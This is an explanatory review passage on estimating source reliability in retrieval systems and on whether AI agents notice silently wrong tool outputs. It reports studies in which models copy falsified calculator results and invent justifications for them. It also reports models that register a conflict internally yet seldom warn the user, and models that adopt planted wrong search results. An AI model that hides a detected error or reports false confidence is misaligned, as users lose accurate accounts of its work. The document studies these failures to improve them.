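Their example uses eight pages and five extraction programs. Four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American, two wrongly give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Because some programs misread the pages, "USA" and "Kenya" each appear 12 times in the extracted data. A method that treated every combination of page and program as a separate source would produce a tie. It could also rate an accurate page as less reliable because a program had misread it.

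Dong and colleagues first estimate whether a page contains a value. Each extraction program has a probability R of extracting a value that is there and a probability Q of extracting one that isn't. An extraction adds log(R/Q) to the log-odds that the page contains the value. The best program in the example has R = 0.99 and Q = 0.01, so it adds 4.6. The worst has R = Q = 0.17 and adds nothing. With this step, they correctly infer that four pages contain "USA" and two contain "Kenya".

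Each page then votes for its value with a weight of

log(nA / (1 − A))

where A is the page's accuracy and n is the number of possible wrong values. If every page is 60% accurate and there are ten wrong values, "USA" has a probability of 99.5%. The method then sets each page's accuracy to the average probability of its facts, giving more weight to facts that the page probably contains, and repeats the whole process.

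The number of possible wrong answers also matters in the example with A, B and C. On a yes/no question, A's answer is more likely to be correct, with a probability of 80%. If there were nine possible wrong answers, B and C would rarely make the same mistake by chance, so their shared answer would have a 67% probability of being correct, compared with 30% for A's.

Separating the two kinds of error reduced the mean squared error of the probabilities assigned to the facts from 0.131 to 0.105. Starting with accuracies based on known facts from Freebase, a public database, reduced it further to 0.054. The researchers also used Freebase to score the results, which probably exaggerates this improvement, but even a partial answer key appears to help a lot.

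Estimated accuracy was almost unrelated to PageRank, which Yao and colleagues used to measure a site's authority. Dong and colleagues manually checked 100 sites with estimated accuracies above 90% and judged 85 of them trustworthy, but only 20 of the 85 had a PageRank in the upper half of the scale. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by estimated accuracy.

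### Reliability estimates in retrieval systems

Hwang, Park and colleagues applied this approach to language models in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024). Their system, RA-RAG, searches each source separately and has a model answer the question from that source's documents alone. A filter replaces the answer with "I don't know" if the documents don't support it. Another program groups answers with the same meaning.

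To estimate reliability, RA-RAG asks every source the same set of questions. All sources start with a weight of 1, and the answer with the highest total weight wins each question. A source's estimated reliability w is the share of its answers that match the winners, ignoring "I don't know". Its new weight is

v = Nw − 1

where N is the number of sources, and the process repeats until the weights stop changing. With nine sources, a reliability of 90% gives a weight of 7.1, and a reliability of 10% gives −0.1.

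The filter does a similar job to the extraction step in Knowledge-Based Trust. When Llama 3 8B received irrelevant documents, it still answered 26% of trivia questions correctly from memory, which would have given the source undeserved credit. The filter reduced that share to 4%.

Hwang and colleagues tested the system on simulated sources, using 200 questions to estimate reliability and another 1,400 to measure accuracy. Each source had relevant documents for 60% of the questions. Reliable sources gave correct information 90% of the time, and unreliable ones 10%. The table shows how many questions from Natural Questions the system answered correctly when it used nine sources and Llama 3 8B.

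| Unreliable sources | Ordinary RAG | Majority vote | RA-RAG | Weights from true reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG did almost exactly as well as a system that knew the true reliabilities, even when seven of the nine sources were unreliable. It succeeded there because the unreliable sources rarely agreed. When the researchers built the false documents, they picked each unreliable source's answer to a question independently from nine wrong answers. If all seven had repeated the same false answer, they would have won most of the first votes, and the two reliable sources would have received low weights.

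RA-RAG's estimates were also reasonably close for three real sources, whose claims it checked using Google News. For two politicians, it estimated reliabilities of 17.5% and 53.9%, compared with 16.5% and 60.6% from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. For an account that posts breaking news, it estimated 66.0%, while manual checking gave 73.8%. The politicians' claims were easier to check because a lot had been written about those claims. Some of the search results may have been fact-checks of the same claims, in which case the method partly had an answer key. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that specialised topics offer much less material for comparison, which would be a problem for an agent that looks up obscure compounds.

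RA-RAG chooses an answer but doesn't calculate a confidence. To get one, an agent would have to put the estimated reliabilities into Bayes' rule, and any error in them would affect the result.

### Scoring documents by their similarity

*CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores the credibility of the documents retrieved for a single question, without needing a history of answers from each source. It uses weak supervision, which combines noisy signals in place of human labels. It converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and assumes that the embeddings of credible documents lie close to that of an unseen "true" document.

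The method compares documents in groups of three. If d₁₂ is the average squared distance between documents 1 and 2, and so on, then the squared distance from document 1 to the true document is

(d₁₂ + d₁₃ − d₂₃) / 2

For example, if d₁₂ = 2 and d₁₃ = d₂₃ = 5, documents 1 and 2 are each at a squared distance of 1 from the true document, and document 3 is at 4. The credibility score is the inverse of this squared distance, so the first two documents score 1 and the third scores 0.25. This is the same method that recovered A's accuracy from pairwise agreement, but with distances instead of agreement rates.

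One version of CrEst adds the credibility scores to the prompt. With Mistral 7B, it raised accuracy on four question sets by 1.8 to 7.0 percentage points. With Gemma 7B, it raised accuracy from 48.8% to 70.3% on one set but lowered it from 26.6% to 22.6% on another. This version runs the model several times, with scores from different embedding programs, and keeps the answer most similar to the others, so some of the gain may come from comparing answers rather than from the scores.

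Similar wording is also weaker evidence than a matching answer. Adila and colleagues corrupted documents by replacing the correct answer with another word of the same kind, which leaves most of the text unchanged. As they corrupted more documents, the false documents became about as close to one another as the true ones were, and the scores became less useful. They acknowledge that the method can favour false documents when more than half of the retrieved documents are unreliable.

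Some newer systems depend less on agreement. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits documents into individual facts and has a language model rate the credibility of each. This can catch a false statement in an otherwise accurate document, and it outperformed earlier methods on three question sets with planted misinformation. But it replaces the missing answer key with a model's judgment, which has its own errors. Such ratings can also help very little. In a preliminary test for *ConflictScore* (2026), a method for finding contradictory evidence, adding a model's ratings of document trustworthiness raised the score on a set of factual questions only from 85.03 to 85.19.

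### When agreement misleads

All the methods based on agreement can fail badly if sources share errors. Suppose B and C get their labels from the same database, so they always agree and are still right 60% of the time. A is right 90% of the time and agrees with each of them on 58% of compounds, as before. The formula for pairwise agreement now gives (2a − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 1, which puts A's accuracy at 58% and B's and C's at 100%. When A disagrees with the other two, the method therefore assigns A's answer a 0% probability of being right, although the correct probability is 86%.

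Errors that different language models share can also weaken these methods. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones.

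All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, so an agent that assumed independent errors and stated 99.99% confidence would be badly overconfident.

The Dawid–Skene method helped little. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, but would have been right on about 94% if the models had made independent errors at the same error rates. Across four datasets, neither Dawid–Skene nor weighting the votes by accuracy closed more than 11% of this gap, even with access to the correct answers. On a second dataset, the best single model was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the panel, but an agent without an answer key wouldn't know which model to choose.

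*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten models, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate models, as in the research Shao and colleagues cite.

Looking for disagreement can't reveal errors that all the judges share. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that a measure based on split votes gives the same score to a panel that is unanimously right and one that is unanimously wrong. It also tests whether the uncertainty left in the Dawid–Skene probabilities can warn of errors. That measure accounts for differences between judges but still assumes that their errors are independent once the true answer is fixed.

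A small answer key is often the best safeguard. Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing the voting method on trusted examples before using it on new data. In the example with the shared database, laboratory results for ten compounds would probably expose the mistake. A source that is right 60% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting all ten right, so B and C would almost certainly get at least one wrong, which would contradict their estimated accuracy of 100%.

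### Average reliability and the question at hand

Even a correct estimate of a source's average reliability may be wrong for the user's question, as with the site that was reliable on politics but not on chemistry. The Dawid–Skene model assumes that an observer's error rates are the same for every item in a given class, so it gives a hard-to-classify toxic compound the same chance of a wrong label as an obvious one. RA-RAG's simulated sources fit this assumption because each was designed to be equally reliable on every question it covered, so the experiment couldn't show how well RA-RAG handles sources whose reliability varies by subject.

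*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a search system that ranks documents partly by their sources' reliability, which its developers set by hand. The system did worse than ordinary search on some questions, and the paper concludes that the system also needs to assess each document's content.

Dong and colleagues allow reliability to vary by website, type of fact and page, so a site could have different accuracies for dates of birth and places of birth. But narrow categories contain little data. In their collection, 74% of web addresses supplied fewer than five facts. The method therefore merges any category with fewer than five facts into a broader one. This merging halved the method's calibration error when it started without known facts.

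A hard cutoff can still produce poor estimates. Suppose a site is right on 80% of all its claims but on only two of five claims about toxicity, or 40%. A compromise between the two rates is to treat the broad record as ten earlier observations, eight of them right, and add the five toxicity claims. The estimate is then (8 + 2) / (10 + 5), or 67%.

The choice matters in the toxicity example, where the classifier's result alone gave a probability of 33%. If the site also lists the compound as toxic, the probability becomes 67% with the broad record, 25% with the narrow one and 50% with the compromise. The weight of ten observations is a guess about how similar the site's subjects are, and developers would have to set it using cases with known answers.

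Reliability also changes over time. Hwang and colleagues estimate it in advance and warn that a good source could suddenly start publishing false information, for example after someone hacks its account. If a source was right in 900 of 1,000 checks and its accuracy then fell to 10%, its average would still be 86% after another 50 checks. Using only the latest 50 checks would reveal the change, but it would make the estimate for a stable source less precise. At 90% accuracy, the standard error would be about 4 percentage points with 50 checks, compared with about 1 with 1,000.

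## Can an agent tell when a usually reliable tool has failed?

Even an accurate, up-to-date error rate is only an average. A calculator that is right 99.9% of the time still returns about one wrong answer in 1,000, in the same format as the right ones and with no error message. Researchers call this a silent tool error. An agent can detect it only by comparing the result with something else, such as its own estimate of the answer.

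### What a disagreement is worth

Suppose the agent's mental estimate is right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent of the calculator's. In 100,000 problems, the two would disagree about 5,095 times:

- In 4,995 cases, only the calculator is right.
- In 95 cases, only the agent is right.
- In 5 cases, both are wrong and give different answers.

The calculator is therefore right in 98% of disagreements. The agent should keep the calculator's answer but lower its confidence from 99.9% to 98%. If it switched to its own estimate, it would be right less than 2% of the time.

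Some checks are more reliable than a full mental calculation. Suppose a calculator is right 99.9% of the time and a third of its errors reverse the sign, while the agent gets the sign right 99.99% of the time. If the calculator returns a negative number where the agent expects a positive one, there is a 77% chance that the calculator is wrong, so the agent has good reason to overrule it.

Repeating the calculation with a separate program whenever the two disagree would be safer still. That would take an extra call in only about 5% of problems, and two independent programs would rarely return the same wrong number.

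### A broken calculator

In 2024, Sun and colleagues tested whether models notice when a calculator gives a wrong answer. They generated 300 equations, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and gave five models a calculator's result for each. They altered the results by replacing a digit, adding or removing digits, or reversing the sign. A result of 25, for example, could become 21, 205 or −25.

When the calculator returned altered results, the models' accuracy fell as much as 47 percentage points below their best accuracy without a calculator. The models often copied the wrong number and invented a justification for it. Only GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 handled reversed signs well.

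The researchers then added one of three warnings to the prompt. One was a disclaimer that the tool could be wrong, with a request to verify the output. Another version added a confidence score for the result, and the third gave a checklist of things to verify, such as the sign and the last digit. The table shows accuracy on altered results when the models wrote out their reasoning.

| Model | No warning | Disclaimer | Confidence score | Checklist |
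|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 81% | 79% | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 89% | 89% | 91% |
| Command-R | 29% | 42% | 44% | 47% |
| Command-R+ | 60% | 84% | 82% | 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93% | 95% | 95% | 90% |

The disclaimer did about as well as the confidence score and the checklist, although those two contained information that an agent would not normally have. Sun and colleagues calculated the score from the number of characters that differed between the altered result and the true answer, so a real tool couldn't supply it without already having the true answer. They based the checklist on the kinds of error they had introduced.

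Warnings can make a model more suspicious without making it better at recognising errors. In another test, the models had to accept or reject results, half of them correct and half altered. The disclaimer lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 70% to 67%, because the smaller models began to reject many correct results as well. GPT-4 was right 94% to 97% of the time with or without a warning.

Whether the models caught an error depended mainly on how many characters had changed, not on how far the number was from the correct answer. They rejected far fewer wrong results when the correct answer was above a million, where people most need a calculator.

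Sun and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro could detect naturally occurring errors from two of a simulated household robot's tools, an object detector and an action planner. The models judged whether each output was acceptable. Their best F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 69 for the detector and 65 for the planner. Adding confidence scores lowered F1 in seven of eight comparisons with the plain prompt. A raw score is hard to use unless the model knows how often the tool is wrong at that score.

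### Correct results that models ignore

In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem in open models trained to write and run Python code while solving mathematics problems. They used a language model to audit more than 32,000 solutions. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong solutions contained a conflict between the model's reasoning and the code's output. In over half of the conflicts, the model kept its own reasoning.

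In one problem, the model had to find the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The code correctly returned 17, but the model answered 18. In every combination of four models and four problem sets, at least 15% of the errors were cases where the model ignored a correct result.

The two findings are compatible because the errors had different sources. In the calculator test, the equation was given and the researchers falsified the output. In the mathematics problems, the interpreter ran the program correctly, but the model had written the program and could have made mistakes in it. Any conflict was between two attempts by the same model, so doubting the code was often sensible.

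The models and tasks differed too. Sun and colleagues gave general-purpose models a single result to use, while Xu and colleagues studied specialised models that reasoned at length and could form a firm view of their own. The prompt for some of these specialised models also allowed them to disbelieve the code's output.

The measurements also covered different mistakes. A test with only wrong results can show that an agent trusts a tool too much but can't show too little trust, which is all that a count of ignored correct results can show.

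The remedy that Xu and colleagues propose uses the model's confidence in its code. For each piece of text (token) in the program, they take the highest probability that the model assigned to any token at that position. The score is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If C is at least 0.96, their system inserts a sentence telling the model to believe the result. Otherwise, it inserts one telling the model to reconsider its code or its reasoning. In a program of 100 tokens, if four have a probability of 50% and the rest 99%, C is 0.963. A fifth token at 50% lowers C to 0.957, so the system tells the model to reconsider.

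This method raised average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the model. It worked about equally well with thresholds from 0.93 to 0.98, but accuracy fell when the threshold was so low that the model always trusted the code, or so high that it never did. On a newer competition set, AIME 2025, three models gained 4 to 7 points.

The score can't reveal a broken interpreter, because the model writes the code before the interpreter returns a result. For a simple equation like those in the calculator test, the code would probably score highly, and the system would instruct the model to rely on the altered number. Xu and colleagues measured accuracy and computing cost, not whether the models' stated confidence was calibrated.

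### Newer agents and silent errors

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* repeats the broken-calculator test with 14 newer models that ran their own code. The researchers gave them 300 arithmetic problems and multiplied or divided each output by a factor of up to 2, reversing the sign in half the cases. Without the tool, the models solved 85% of the problems on average. On problems they could solve without it, they still accepted the tool's wrong output 34% of the time.

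The rate ranged from 5% for Muse-Glimmer-30B to 60% for GPT-5.4-nano. It was also higher when the result was harder for a model to check. On problems the models could solve, they adopted 13% of wrong sums but 58% of wrong logarithms. On the same problems, they adopted 51% of wrong outputs that had the right sign, compared with 16% of those that had the wrong sign.

Six of the models adopted wrong outputs 40% of the time when the code tool produced them, but only 2% of the time when the user supplied the same outputs. The two conditions also differed in whether the model could call a tool, so the source alone may not explain the gap.

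Models often detected a wrong tool output but still gave the wrong answer. In the runs where two Qwen reasoning models adopted a wrong output, they mentioned a conflict 88% and 96% of the time and wrote down the correct value 73% and 64% of the time. They warned the user in 0% and 7% of those runs. Simple classifiers could distinguish correct outputs from altered ones almost perfectly using the internal activations of three models, so the activations contained information about the errors that the models' answers didn't reflect.

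Stale information causes similar mistakes. The researchers also edited search results to contain plausible wrong answers. Some of these had once been correct, such as Olaf Scholz as the current German chancellor. On 90 questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted 49% to 59% of the wrong answers. They adopted 33% to 40% even on questions they had answered correctly without searching.

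Agents don't always accept a wrong tool result. *ToolGate* (2026), which studies agents that interpret images, reports that wrong tool outputs overturned a correct answer in 43 of 309 cases, or 14%. An agent looking at an image has its own evidence to compare with the output, but an agent using a toxicity classifier may have very little. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, found that agents' agreement with a classifier tool rose from 60% to 98% as model size increased from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Agreeing with the classifier would be a mistake only where the agent had better evidence than the classifier did.

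### What an agent's suspicion is worth

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often agents notice a fault partway through a longer task. Six models treated the result as a problem in 91% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error and in 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 27% of trials when the call had succeeded.

An agent's suspicion of a plausible wrong value therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 0.59 / 0.27, or about 2.2. If one call in 1,000 fails silently, suspicion raises the probability of a fault from 0.1% to 0.22%. The agent should run a further check, but it should not reject the result on suspicion alone.

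Kraishan also added an instruction to check every result, which barely changed how often the two models tested detected faults. The instruction may have had less effect than the disclaimer in the calculator test because these agents had to detect the fault while following a plan. Three reasoning models had detection rates that averaged 9 percentage points lower than those of their non-reasoning counterparts.

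An exact consistency check can provide much stronger evidence that a tool has failed. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) checks that the number of database records that meet a condition and the number that don't add up to the total. Suppose a database holds 120 tumour samples and ignores a quality-control filter without reporting an error. It returns 120 for the samples that passed and 120 for those that didn't. The sum is 240, so at least one count is wrong.

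Such faults occur in real services. Dip and colleagues tested 15 public research databases and search services. Ten ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the count for the unfiltered search. ChEMBL, a database of bioactive compounds, returned a count of 2.9 million records instead of 4,225.

When failures are rare, most of a check's alarms will be false unless its false-alarm rate is very low. If one call in 1,000 fails and the check catches every failure, it must flag fewer than one in 1,000 correct results for most alarms to be genuine. The count identity held on all 25 live queries that Dip and colleagues tried, but that is too few to show that false alarms are so rare. Missing values, or records added between queries, can also break the identity.

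### Confidence after a warning

Most of these tests measured accuracy, adoption or detection, but Dip and colleagues also report stated confidence. They asked agents how many of 400 records met two or three conditions, while a faulty server returned plausible wrong counts. Seven open models gave a wrong count in 74% of runs, and three GPT-5.6 models did so in 59% to 89%. Sending every call twice didn't help the open models, because the fault repeated.

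When a program warned the open models that a count had failed the consistency check, their average confidence fell to 0.43, compared with 1.00 on runs without faults. But 70% of faulted runs still ended in a wrong count, so at most 30% ended in a correct one, and 0.43 was probably too high. The study doesn't report how often answers were right at each level of confidence, so it can't show how well calibrated the agents were.

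The agents answered wrongly 70% of the time after a warning. Telling them that they could answer "cannot be determined" cut this to 18%, although the rate ranged from 0% to 59% between models. This permission made almost no difference without a consistency check. When the program withheld the failed count and accepted only checked counts, wrong answers fell to 1.7%.

The agents avoided those errors mainly by declining to answer. If a quarter of the runs had faults, the protected agents would answer 67% of the questions and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. Unprotected agents would answer 90% and get 24.6% wrong. The check also misses faults that keep the counts consistent with one another. On six new types of fault, it reduced wrong answers only from 61% to 25%.

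An agent that rejects a tool's result and answers anyway should base its confidence on how well it performs without the tool. In a small calculator test in *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B solved 83% of school mathematics problems when the calculator returned correct results, 52% when it returned nothing useful and 14% when it returned misleading results. An agent that recognised the failure and set the results aside should therefore be about 52% confident in its answers on problems like these.
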